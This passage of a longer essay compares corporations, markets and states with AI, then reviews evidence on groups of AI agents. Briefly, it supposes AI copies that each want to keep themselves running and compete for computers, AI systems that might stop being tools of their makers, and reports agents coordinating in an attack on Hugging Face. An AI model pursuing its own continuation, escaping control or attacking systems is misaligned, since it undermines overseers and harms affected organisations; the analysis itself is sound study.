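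In the same review, c had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on later tasks across 857 groups. Members' average intelligence had a correlation of only 0.06, in a smaller set of 366 groups. However, earlier reviews of group performance found a correlation of 0.28 with average intelligence. By that estimate, measuring the group as a whole predicts its success about as well as testing its members separately.

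Collective intelligence may not be a single factor. When Rowe, Hattie and Munro tested 85 students in 29 groups, two factors fitted the scores better than one, though the sample was small. They also describe a review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues that found a single factor for well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles, but several for tasks that involve planning, creativity or conflicting interests. Most of what governments and companies do is less structured. Researchers from the original team have since reanalysed the 22 studies and now divide collective intelligence into memory, attention and reasoning (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025, *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*).

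It seems likely that some small groups are better than others across many laboratory tasks, and that both clever members and good teamwork contribute. This gives little support to the idea that institutions have a general intelligence far above that of the people in them.

### How able are corporations?

Arbital describes corporations as superhuman at mental tasks that many people can share. At other tasks, it says, their ability ranges from below human to that of a very able person. They have no basic speed advantage over their staff, it argues, because "speed does not parallelize". It also says they are "usually strategically dumber than their smartest employee", and often dumber than their chief executives.

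The claim about speed is correct about how much a company can get done in a given time, but wrong about how quickly it can react. A newspaper with 200 reporters can cover 200 events in an evening, which would take one reporter most of a year. But none of the 200 writes any faster than before, and a story that has to go from reporter to editor to lawyer may take longer than if one person wrote and published it. Under Amdahl's law, steps that must be done in sequence limit how much adding workers can speed up a job. A group of AI systems might also react faster than a company, since its members could themselves run faster than people.

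Arbital's view of strategy is plausible, because a good strategy has to be a single coherent plan and the people in charge have to recognise it. Prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, can combine many forecasts into a single price, but Arbital identifies no comparable method for combining strategic skill. It also offers no measurements to support its comparison with the smartest employee, and hindsight makes that comparison unfair. If a thousand employees each tossed a coin to answer ten yes-or-no questions about the company's future, on average about one of them would get all ten right and look like a better strategist than the board. To show that companies waste their best strategists, one would have to pick out those people beforehand and see whether they kept being right.

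The Go example also depends on which year's tools are allowed. In 2016, a company beat one of the world's best Go players by building AlphaGo, which a 2010 limit on tools would rule out.

Large scientific collaborations look like the best counter-examples to Arbital's verdict. In 2012, two teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, announced that they had found the Higgs boson, a particle physicists had sought for decades. The teams' later paper combining their measurements of its mass had more than 5,000 authors, none of whom could have built the detectors and analysed the data alone.

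Much of this work fits Arbital's account, since thousands of people can build different parts of a detector and study different parts of the data. But the physicists also had to judge whether the particle was really there, which was difficult. They used two detectors of different designs, run by separate teams, so that a fault in one was unlikely to appear in the other. This lowered ρ in the formula for shared errors. Institutions can therefore improve a group's judgement by how they arrange the work, an ability Arbital's list leaves out.

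The original idea came from far fewer people. The 1964 papers that proposed the mechanism behind the Higgs boson each had one to three authors. This fits the view that large groups are better at carrying out a project than at coming up with the idea for it.

A mathematical experiment in 2009 suggests that groups can sometimes share the thinking as well. Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician, invited anyone to help find a new, more elementary proof of a known theorem by commenting on his blog. Over 37 days, 27 people contributed about 800 substantial comments, and by the end Gowers was confident that they had found one. The contributors included Gowers and Terence Tao, both winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and nobody knows how long either would have taken alone. But people posted half-formed ideas that others corrected and developed within hours,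 which suggests that the search for a proof can be partly parallel, even though the steps of the finished proof follow a strict order.

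## Institutions as information processors and as agents

People who call a market or a company an artificial intelligence may mean that it processes information, or that it has goals and acts on them. A market can spread news of a tin shortage around the world without having a goal, but a company that decides to open a tin mine looks much more like it has one. The worst fears about AI concern what a powerful system would try to do, so they apply to institutions only if institutions try to do things.

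### What prices do

In his 1945 article *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek described how a market spreads information. He gave the example of tin becoming scarcer, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has disappeared. He argued that people who use tin don't need to know the cause, only that tin costs more than it did, which gives them a reason to use less of it.

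Suppose the price of tin rises from $20 to $30 a kilo. For a firm that cans beans, glass jars would cost the same as tin at $25, so it switches to jars. For an electronics firm, doing without tin solder would cost the equivalent of $80 a kilo, so it keeps buying tin. Glass then becomes more expensive too, and some jam makers switch to plastic. Hayek thought such adjustments would spread to the substitutes for tin, and to the substitutes for those substitutes, although hardly anyone involved would know what had started them.

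The political scientist Henry Farrell gave a modern version in *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023). A company that makes car batteries needs to know what lithium costs, but not how miners extract it. Much of what the miners know is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down and perhaps nobody could. The price lets the battery maker benefit from that know-how without learning it.

Markets are therefore an exception to Weyl's claim that groups need common knowledge. The bean canner can respond correctly without knowing what the electronics firm knows, or even that any other firm has noticed the shortage.

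A price also leaves out a great deal. It reflects what buyers are willing and able to pay, so a wealthy hobbyist may outbid a clinic that needs the metal more. According to Farrell, Hayek accepted that markets are incapable of justice and thought nobody should try to make them just.

### What the summaries leave out

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, argued in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022) that people invented computers, government offices and markets to handle more information than one mind can. Each reduces reality to a narrow set of inputs and then looks for patterns in them. A tax office, for example, works from the entries on a family's form and has almost no other information about the family.

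Danzig's main example of a machine is deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI, in which a program with many layers of calculation finds patterns in large amounts of data. He thought the systems differ most in how they obtain their inputs: "markets seduce, bureaucracies command, and machines scavenge".

| System | What it takes in | How it usually gets it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
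| Market | Prices | By offering people something they want | The needs of people who can't pay |
| Bureaucracy | Entries on forms | By ordering people to supply them | Circumstances that no box on the form covers |
| Deep learning | Digital data | By collecting what people have already recorded | Rare cases, and anything nobody recorded |

Whether this makes markets intelligent depends on the definition of intelligence, and Danzig's is loose. He applies the word to things that share a cluster of features, including an opaque ability to take in information and turn it into something more valuable. Opacity matters because people tend to call a process they can follow mere computation. If we could predict what markets would do, he observes, we wouldn't need them. But counting opacity as a feature makes intelligence depend on the observer, since a chess program would stop counting as intelligent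 as soon as somebody fully understood it.

Danzig thinks that intelligence, like beauty, depends on who is judging it, and that a definition is worth using if it helps people see something. His comparison of bureaucracies and markets with AI helps explain why bureaucratic forms and algorithms frustrate people in similar ways. It doesn't show that a market has aims or can do the wide range of tasks that definitions of superintelligence require.

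Farrell and Shalizi, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, call these summaries coarse-grainings. A coarse-graining is a simplified picture of something complicated, meant to keep its most important features. Macaques rely on one when they exchange signals of submission, which let each monkey predict who would win a fight without remembering every past encounter.

Modern societies need summaries that work among millions of strangers. Farrell and Shalizi's examples include prices, official statistics, bureaucratic standards and opinion polls. They take their explanation from Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and the study of administration, who thought people build large institutions because no individual mind can cope with the world's complexity.

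A summary loses information whenever different situations produce the same summary. The average income in a village of ten is $30,000 if everybody earns $30,000, but also if nine people earn $10,000 and one earns $210,000. Someone who has only the average can't tell these cases apart, however cleverly they analyse it. Farrell suggests that prices, bureaucratic categories and polls may lose even more detail than AI language models do. Polls report political opinions that people may not hold in any coherent form.

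Acting on a summary can also damage what the summary leaves out. The political scientist James Scott, whom Farrell discusses, began *Seeing Like a State* (1998) with the example of German foresters who came to treat a forest as a quantity of timber. They replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species and cleared the undergrowth. The first generation of trees grew well, but the second did much worse, partly because the foresters had disrupted the processes that kept the soil fertile.

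None of this requires an institution to have aims. Farrell and Shalizi think that markets, bureaucracies and democracies have none, though people often talk as if they did. Farrell compares this impression to a Ouija board, where several people move the pointer and it seems to spell out someone else's thoughts. He accepts, though, that these systems have collective tendencies that are hard to trace to what any particular person wants.

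This is convincing for markets. The tin market holds no meeting to decide how much tin the world should use, and it can't give reasons or make promises. Courts, companies and ministries do all of these things, so the idea that they have views of their own is harder to dismiss.

### How a group can hold a view

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend that idea in *Group Agency* (2011). Firms and courts can count as agents under List's definition, but a sceptic will object that a group's "view" is only shorthand for what most of its members think. List and Pettit reply with a puzzle called the discursive dilemma.

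Three judges have to decide whether a man is liable for breaking a contract. By law, he is liable if the contract forbade him to do something and he did it, and otherwise he isn't. The judges disagree:

| | Did the contract forbid it? | Did he do it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

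Each judge reasons well, but the majority holds that the contract forbade the act, that the man did it, and that he isn't liable, which contradicts the law that all three judges accept. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, traces the puzzle to the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager and to Pettit, and notes that List and Pettit turned it into an impossibility theorem.

They published the theorem in 2002. It concerns groups that vote on propositions with this kind of logical connection, and it shows that no voting rule can do all of the following:

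- work for any combination of views, so long as each member's own views are consistent;
- give every member equal weight;
- settle each proposition by looking only at members' views on that proposition, and treat all propositions alike;
- always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

The table above is enough to prove this for three judges. A rule that gives members equal weight and treats all propositions alike can only count supporters. "The contract forbade it", "he did it" and "he isn't liable" each have two supporters, so the rule must accept all of them or none. If it accepts them all, the court contradicts itself. If it accepts none, the court must hold that the contract didn't forbid the act, that he didn't do it and that he is liable, which is also a contradiction.

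A court that wants to be consistent therefore can't follow the majority on all three questions. It could vote only on liability and find the man not liable, but then it couldn't justify the verdict by the majority's findings on the contract and the act. Or it could vote on those two questions and apply the law to the results, but then it would hold him liable although two of its three judges think he isn't.

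Pettit also described a case in which a group reaches a conclusion that none of its members accepts. Three workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that this is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device would work and they could bear the loss of pay. Each worker doubts a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the purchase. But each condition still has the support of two workers, so if they vote on the conditions separately and follow the results, they will buy the device.

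List and Pettit think groups often need to reason like this. A company that signs contracts, or a court whose rulings bind later courts, has to keep its commitments consistent over many years and votes. Sometimes it can do that only by adopting a position that most of its current members reject. To predict what such a group will do, one has to know its past commitments and how it draws conclusions from them, as well as what its members think about the question at hand.

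They don't claim that the group has a mind separate from its members. The members' views and the procedure determine the group's judgement, so a clerk who had both could work it out on paper. The puzzle shows that a group can hold a position its members lack. Whether holding positions and acting on them is enough for agency depends on how much one thinks agency requires.

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* describes what it calls a first empirical test of whether the dilemma requires social science to accept that groups have minds. The researchers found no break between a group's attitudes and those of its members. Their results hinted that people expect a different standard of rationality from a majority vote than from an individual. They concluded that the theory is about how to design institutions, not what groups are. Their reading fits the clerk's calculation well, but a company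 that acts on its adopted position for decades behaves in ways that a survey of its staff wouldn't predict.

Being an agent doesn't make a group clever. The court that finds the man liable may be wrong, and it has no knowledge of contracts beyond that of its judges. Runciman (2023) makes a similar point about states in *The Handover*, using a training exercise in which managers pretend that a carpet is a river full of sharks. Nobody can cross alone, so they have to combine their strength and agree on a plan. A group can do one without the other. The migrant workers who built the stadiums for the 2022 World Cup in Qatar combined their strength, but other people made the plans.

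Hobbes thought that people were often more foolish in groups than alone, and he wanted the state, which he called an artificial man, to work even under a stupid king. Runciman concludes that such a state outdoes individuals in what it can make happen, not in how well it thinks, and he calls this "superagency".

### The runaway corporation

In December 2017 two science fiction writers, Ted Chiang and Charles Stross, each compared corporations to the dangerous machines that technologists worry about. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) began with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the task of picking strawberries and destroys civilisation to make room for strawberry fields. In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk at a hacker conference, Stross used the better-known paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paper clips and which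 turns everything it can reach into them.

Their shared argument has roughly these steps:

1. A corporation is an artificial agent, which people created and which acts on goals.
2. Whatever it sells, its overriding goal is money or growth.
3. The people inside it can see the harm this does, but have little reason or power to stop it.
4. Outside controls are too weak or too slow.
5. Corporations therefore already behave like the AI that people fear, pursuing a narrow goal at everyone else's expense.

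Stross calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". He dates their development to between 1553 and 1844, the year a British law first let people register a company for a fee instead of obtaining a royal charter or an act of Parliament. A registered company was a legal person, separate from its owners. Runciman adds that people can copy the modern company and the modern state from place to place almost as they copy machines, which helps to explain how a similar design came to work in both Denmark and South Korea. List and Pettit's work is the best philosophical support for this step, which is probably the safest part of the argument.

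The claim about a single overriding goal is much weaker. Stross says that every firm has a hidden goal of maximising revenue, but also that Musk's companies aim to maximise shareholders' returns, and these goals can conflict. For example, a shop that sold $10 notes for $9 would have enormous revenue but soon go bankrupt. Later in the talk, Stross admits that firms have several aims at once, including their stated purpose, profit, new markets and whatever the person in charge wants. Chiang also describes firms as monomaniacal. An economist who loves his fiction dismissed the essay as "an incoherent mess that went nowhere" in *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017).

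Chiang adds a point about insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea. He grants that executives have insight but argues that capitalism doesn't reward them for using it, because under capitalism they learn to replace their own idea of what is good with whatever the market decides. Stross thinks individuals can't do much in any case, since a company can replace its staff, even its chief executive, much as a body replaces its cells.

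Stross attributes the failure of outside controls to industries that place their own people in the agencies meant to regulate them, and to laws that arrive too late. He said a European rule requiring websites to warn visitors about cookies, the small files that help to track them, might have been useful in 1993 or 1996, but it didn't appear until 2011. By then companies had other ways to track people.

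His largest example is the car. He argued that one can see the harm only by looking at carmakers together with the oil, road-building and insurance industries around them. He cited the World Health Organization's figure of about 1.25 million road deaths a year.

The same example shows that controls can work. Stross acknowledged that cars in the 1950s didn't have seat belts as standard, and he credited government regulation for the improvement in safety since then. Firms also don't last as long as one would expect runaway machines to. By his figures, a typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, lasted 60 years in the 1950s and lasts less than 20 now, mostly because other firms acquire it. A changing ecosystem of companies might still do lasting harm, but the danger would then resemble a market more than a single agent with a goal.

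Runciman's version gives more weight to the benefits. He calls the rise of modern states and companies "the First Singularity" and credits them with helping to reduce poverty and disease, during two centuries in which life expectancy more than doubled. But he also blames them for world wars, colonial exploitation and environmental damage, and warns that they have the power to kill everyone. Including states makes the argument stronger, because only states have ever controlled nuclear arsenals.

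### Alexander's reply

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, accepted much of the comparison between corporations and AI. He counted both corporations and future AI systems as non-human optimisers, along with evolution, which optimises for reproduction, and politics, which optimises for winning elections. But he objected that Chiang used the comparison to dismiss the danger from AI.

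Chiang had argued that technology billionaires imagine a ruthless AI because they are ruthless themselves. Alexander answered that such resemblances are easy to find and are not evidence about the thing people fear. Some Hollywood celebrities who campaign against global warming work in an industry with a record of sexual harassment, but that is not evidence about carbon dioxide. Fusion power stations would resemble stars, but that is no reason to think engineers will never build one. He also pointed out that the worry didn't start in Silicon Valley. Its main early proponents were Bostrom, at Oxford, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who Alexander believed was living in Chicago at the time.

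Several readers commented that Alexander had misread the essay, because Chiang was writing about capitalism and used the fear of AI only to illustrate it. That is true of most of the essay, and Alexander's reply doesn't answer its criticism of companies. But Chiang also wrote that the technologists' fears are evidence of an inability to see moderation as a virtue, not of a real threat. Alexander's objection is fair to that extent, because where a belief came from doesn't settle whether it is true.

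Chiang was also doubtful because he thought it odd that an AI could solve problems no human could, yet never ask whether covering the Earth in strawberries was wise. Alexander's discussion of Facebook suggests an answer. The company consists of people who know that users enjoy spending time with friends in person, so in a sense the company knows it too, but it has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

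If Alexander is right about Facebook, Chiang's own example counts against him. Chiang believes that companies full of capable, insightful people still pursue narrow goals. He therefore already accepts that a system can understand the harm it does and carry on, which he found hard to believe about an AI.

### The people inside and the rivals outside

The Arbital article also challenges the comparison, arguing that most corporations are much less single-minded than a paperclip maximizer because they depend on people who have lives of their own. An executive may turn down a profitable scheme out of laziness or fear of prison. Having a rival's chief executive murdered might benefit a firm, but much of the gain would go to people other than those who had risked arrest. Even the staff of a tobacco company, which the article gives as an example of a corporation that behaves psychopathically towards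 the outside world, might refuse to be turned into paper clips.

Firms also face opponents that can keep up with them, because other companies, governments, trading partners and the public all consist of people who think as fast as the firm's staff and are at least as intelligent. The article contrasts firms with an AI that thinks and acts before any human organisation can respond, improves itself, and adds perfectly cooperative copies of itself instead of hiring strangers who have to talk to one another.

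Human staff are a stronger safeguard against goals that would ruin the staff themselves than against goals that would harm only other people. Tobacco companies found plenty of employees willing to sell a product that killed their customers, and states have found enough officials to organise genocides. People are also slower to object when the harm is gradual and each person contributes only a little, as with climate change. So human staff probably make a company unlikely to deliberately exterminate everyone, but it could still do terrible things. This protection also lasts only as long as institutions need people to do their work.

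Officials can think as fast as a company and still respond too late. Those who wrote the cookie rule were as quick-witted as the people who built the tracking systems, but they took much longer to agree on a law. A society can usually survive a fifteen-year delay when the harm grows slowly, but the same delay might be fatal against an opponent that could act decisively within a day.

### From corporations to AI

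Chiang concludes that corporations are the danger that deserves our attention. He was far more worried about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about a machine waking up, and he wanted companies to reconsider how they practise capitalism without abandoning it. This is a reason to worry less about AI only if AI is fairly safe, or so unlikely to become powerful that attention to it is wasted. Comparing corporations to AI supports neither claim. According to Arbital, people derail the discussion when they use the comparison to call corporations the real danger without first arguing that superintelligence is harmless or improbable.

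The two dangers may also be connected. One of Alexander's commenters argued that if the companies most likely to build a powerful AI care mainly about money, then Chiang's complaint about capitalism describes part of the risk from AI, perhaps the main part. Danzig similarly expected the most immediate and important problems to come from how bureaucracies and markets use machine intelligence. This conclusion is better than Chiang's because it assumes only that institutions will use AI for their existing purposes. It is least reliable for later systems, which might not remain tools of the institutions that made them.

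Others find corporations reassuring, because we have lived with these powerful and imperfectly controlled systems for centuries and so may manage to live with AI. Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, gave a careful version of this argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), where "x-risk" means a risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. She summarised the usual case for alarm as follows: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably differ from ours in ways that are bad for us, and systems much more capable than people will probably get their way, so the future will be very bad.

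Grace then put corporations in place of the AI systems. Corporations pursue goals that don't quite match what people want, they can do far more than any individual, and they seek power. The same reasoning implies that they will ruin the future. Most people think corporations cause real but manageable problems, so Grace concluded that the original argument must be missing something.

She foresaw the reply that corporations are different because they consist of people, aren't clever enough or don't pursue their goals consistently enough. She answered that the case for alarm should then include these differences and show that AI lacks whatever has restrained corporations. This is a fair demand, and the Arbital article partly meets it with its points about speed, copying and staff who would refuse. But with those points included, the argument depends on predictions about how fast, unified and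 far ahead of its rivals an AI would be, and can no longer rest on the general claim that capable systems with imperfect goals lead to disaster.

The further claim that AI will turn out tolerable requires AI to resemble corporations in the features that kept them in check. That is the hardest part to defend, since the machines people worry about most wouldn't consist of humans or run at human speed. The record of institutions is also less reassuring than it looks. Runciman remarks that institutions haven't killed us all so far, but that nobody can be sure they never will. And people could only be asking this in a world where institutions haven't done so.

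Danzig notes that people once found markets and bureaucracies artificial and alienating, and he expects unease about machines to fade in the same way. It may fade even if the machines don't become safer.

Danzig also thinks our experience with institutions shows how to govern AI. Engineers usually test and certify a machine before putting it to use. He would treat an AI that keeps changing more like a junior official, who starts on probation, works under a supervisor, submits to audits, and gains wider responsibilities or loses the job depending on the results. He expects regulation of AI to develop as it did for markets and bureaucracies. People first welcomed those as neutral and efficient, then discovered the values hidden in them when things went wrong, and brought in inspectors, auditors and judges.

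This requires that methods developed for people also work on machines. Supervision works on officials partly because they want a salary, a promotion and a good reputation. A machine may have nothing comparable to lose. Audits carry over better, since auditors can examine what a machine has done regardless of its goals. But the auditors have to be able to understand the records and check them before serious harm occurs.

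Societies developed their controls on markets and bureaucracies over centuries, and Danzig warned that the speed at which machines operate and spread will leave less time to reflect and react. Stross saw the same problem in regulating new technologies, and told his audience that he had no answer to it.

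## Groups of AI systems compared with groups of people

Many limits on what an organisation can do come from the limits of its people. In Weyl's car factory, for example, no worker can learn the whole process. Firms also have to find and train staff, who speak slowly, forget things, compete for promotion and eventually leave. Some of these limits might not apply to a group of AI systems, because its members would be very different from people.

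*From AGI to ASI* lists six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow as computers improve. Each would relax a familiar limit on human organisations:

| Advantage | What it involves | Human limit it would relax |
|---|---|---|
| Faster input and output | Language models can already take in several books in seconds | Slow reading and speech, and the meetings and summaries that make up for them |
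| Faster thinking | More computing power speeds up reasoning | Slow decisions, and steps that workers can't share |
| Larger memory | A system can keep far more material in mind at once | The need to divide knowledge among narrow specialists |
| Moving between computers | A system can outlast the machine it runs on | Staff who fall ill, retire or can't relocate |
| Exact copying | A copy has the original's program and its memories | Hiring, training and turnover |
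| Shared experience | Copies can pool what each of them has learned | Newcomers repeating lessons their colleagues have already learned |

Exact copying would probably change organisations the most. A company with one outstanding engineer has only one of her. If she were a program, the company could run a thousand copies, each starting with everything the original knew about the project. Nobody would have to stop work to train them, so one of the delays that Brooks described would disappear. The company would still have to pay for each copy's computers and electricity.

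Identical copies of an AI system could share experience more fully than colleagues can by talking. When an AI system learns, its internal numbers change, and the copies could average the changes from each one's experience. But according to the paper, watching someone else act isn't always enough to learn how to act. For example, a recording of a driver who swerved doesn't show what would have happened if she had braked.

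Faster communication might also flatten hierarchies. If a chief executive spent ten minutes with each of 100,000 employees, the conversations would take about eight working years, so large firms rely on layers of managers who summarise what the people below them know. According to the paper, an AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee. Faster thinking would help with steps that must be done in order, which limit how much adding workers can speed up a task (Amdahl's law). A planner who thinks ten times faster can do ten hours of planning in one.

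But slow speech may have a benefit. The paper mentions Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep models of the world and of one another because they can exchange so little information. Machines that can send everything may have less need to work out what matters.

None of the six advantages removes conflicts of interest. Copies that all want the same outcome have no reason to compete for promotion or hide their mistakes from one another. But if each copy wants to keep itself running, their goals differ, and they may compete for the same computers. If one firm tells its copy to buy at a low price and another tells its copy to sell at a high one, the two copies will also bargain against each other. The paper describes both close cooperation among similar copies and market-like competition among varied specialists as possible.

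The list also describes what computers make possible, and present systems do only some of it. Most models stop learning when their training ends, so what an agent discovers while working usually reaches other agents through written notes or the training of a later model.

### Shared mistakes

Copying an AI system adds workers but not necessarily independent judgement. If the correlation between the copies' errors is 0.8, averaging the estimates of ten copies is about as accurate as averaging those of 1.22 independent judges. For a million copies, the figure is 1.25.

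Measured correlations between different AI models come close to that figure. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three rival companies. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 after removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. At 0.77, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which would make a large crowd equivalent to between three and ten independent forecasters.

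That comparison is rough because the human range comes from earlier research, not from people answering the same questions. The choice of questions affects how correlated forecasters' errors are, because all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

A much larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), measured how often two models chose the same answer on multiple-choice tests when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

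Some of this agreement may not reflect a shared way of thinking. Certain wrong answers are tempting to anyone, and if the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on correct answers that are marked as mistakes. But if the pattern holds, better models will be better judges individually, and combining their judgements will help less.

Shared errors also make it harder for a group to reach a good answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select that answer. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote also counted weak and strong models equally, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

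Copies of one model don't always give the same answer, because a language model usually chooses among likely next words partly at random. Asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer can therefore remove occasional errors, but not an error the model makes every time.

### Two million agents without an organisation

Collective intelligence also requires members to use one another's work. The *Superminds Test* of April 2026 examined whether this happens by itself on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents with more than two million members. The researchers planted agents disguised as ordinary members, had them post three kinds of task, and observed what the others did.

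| Task | Posts | Posts with no reply | What the replies achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a very hard exam question | 2,158 | 98.4% | Someone gave the right answer to 4 questions |
| Solve a simple sum using facts scattered across several comments | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 17 replies were correct |
| Continue a count by posting the next number | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 replies were correct |

Two of the models that most often power MoltBook's agents, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 7.0% and 15.7% of the exam questions correctly when working alone. The whole society answered about 0.2% correctly.

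Nearly all of that gap comes from questions that drew no comments. Of the 35 exam questions that did draw comments, four received at least one correct comment, and the discussion as a whole reached the right answer on three. The two models working alone got five and seven of those 35 right. With so few questions, these differences mean little, but there is no sign that discussion helped. The researchers also removed comments that gave an answer outright and showed the rest to nine models before they tried the questions. Three models did better with the comments, one did the same and five did worse. About three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant, and many simply praised the question.

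The results of the scattered-facts task are more encouraging. Very few agents tried to solve the sum, but 11 of the 12 that did got it right, so they could combine information from several sources.

MoltBook's agents had no job to do and nothing to gain by answering. Two million people would probably also do badly if somebody posted an exam question on a public noticeboard. The test is therefore good evidence that having many agents isn't enough to create collective intelligence, but weak evidence about agents in an organisation that gives them roles and a shared goal. AI agents do work together in some settings. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's agents coordinated at scale in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

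### Organised groups at equal cost

Developers often organise AI agents into teams, for example by having one plan the work and others carry it out, or by having several debate a question. These teams often beat a single model, but they use much more computing power, so a fair test has to give the single model the same amount.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, ran such a test with four models. The questions required linking several facts, such as who designed a building and where that architect was born. A single agent and five kinds of team had the same limit on "thinking tokens", the pieces of words a model writes while reasoning towards an answer.

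With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% correct, the debating team 38.8%, and the other four teams between 33.3% and 38.1%. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 42.6%, and the three best teams were within a percentage point of it. The teams clearly did better than the single agent only with 100 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning.

Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that team members write from C. Then

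I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message can leave out something in the original material, but it can't add information about the answer that the material didn't contain. Someone who has read a whole case file therefore has at least as much to go on as someone who has read only colleagues' summaries of it.

The theorem assumes that the single agent has the whole file and uses it perfectly. Tran and Kiela tested the second assumption by corrupting the text. The single agent still did better when they replaced 30% of the text with random words, but at 70% a team that worked through the question in steps did better, perhaps because its steps helped filter out the random words. Their experiments used only text questions, without the tools that agents use for practical work.

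Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, found a similar pattern in a wider audit of nine studies, including Tran and Kiela's. He compared groups of agents with single models that could answer several times and vote, or that had a matching limit on some resource. On average the groups were 4.2 percentage points less accurate, and they were no more accurate than the single models in 74% of 474 comparisons. In the comparisons with a matched resource limit, the average deficit was 1.2 points. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these figures don't show how often groups help in general.

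One of the nine, by Choi and colleagues, shows that a group can outperform a single agent without benefiting from discussion. Across 14 combinations of model and test, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time. If the five had simply voted on their first answers without debating, they would have been right 74.7% of the time.

Debate can make answers worse because agents copy one another's mistakes. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, five copies of a small model debated general-knowledge and reasoning questions. After debating, they were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% when the model answered five times independently.

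### When groups of agents help

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi identifies three conditions under which communication can improve agents' accuracy. The agents may start with different information, they may have an outside check on which answers are right, or they may be different models that make different mistakes.

A group can benefit a great deal when its members have different information. Suppose three agents each see the result of one fair coin toss and have to say whether the total number of heads is odd. One agent alone, or two who compare coins, can do no better than guess, but all three together can answer with certainty. The data processing inequality doesn't imply that a single agent would do at least as well here, because no agent starts with all the information.

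But agents also have to share their information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of the small model a choice among four candidates. The facts given to all five favoured the wrong candidate, while each agent also had private facts that favoured the right one. The group chose correctly 18.2% of the time, worse than the 25% expected from guessing. One copy given all the facts was right 92.5% of the time. Every agent mentioned all its private facts in only 6% of cases. Psychologists designed tasks of this kind for human groups, which often fail them in the same way, so faster communication doesn't by itself solve the problem. Newer and larger models might do better.

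Software suits groups better, because agents can divide a program into parts and test whether each part works. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes programs together with proofs that they are correct. Its agents split a problem into smaller goals and share their progress. This organisation let a team make good use of far more computing power than agents working in sequence could. Giving one team more computing power was better than starting a second, separate team until the first had made about 1,200 calls to the model, compared with about 22 calls for agents working in sequence.

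In *Agensh* (2026), agents tried to recreate existing software. On one task, a program that converts documents between formats, a single agent's version passed 33.9% of the tests after six hours. A team of 128 reached 50.9% in the same time, and a team of 1,024 reached 55.1%. The larger teams presumably used far more computing power, though, and going from 128 to 1,024 agents added only about four percentage points.

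Evidence about large teams is scarce, partly because they are expensive to run. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) concludes in favour of teams and involved more than 8,000 agent runs. But it tested single teams of 16 to 100 agents on only four tasks, with one to five runs at each size. On one task, a team of 100 needed 140 advanced processors at once for 12 hours.

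Tests that give a single agent and a group the same amount of computation measure efficiency, not the most a group can achieve. One engineer may do more per hour than a department does per person, yet only the department can design an airliner. In Tran and Kiela's experiments, letting a single agent think for longer than 1,000 or 2,000 tokens improved its results little. If a group can keep improving beyond that point, it may be worth using even though it wastes some effort. But this advantage may shrink as models improve. Tran and Kiela cite work by Yubin Kim and colleagues in which teams helped most with weaker models or harder tasks, and helped less or made results worse as the underlying model became more capable.

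### Whether the next step will be social

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), who all work with a Google research team, expect groups to matter more as AI advances. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, they expect billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents to become more intelligent together, in the way a city grows. An intelligence explosion is a period in which intelligence grows extremely fast. People often picture it as one machine improving itself until it surpasses everyone, but they call this picture "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption".

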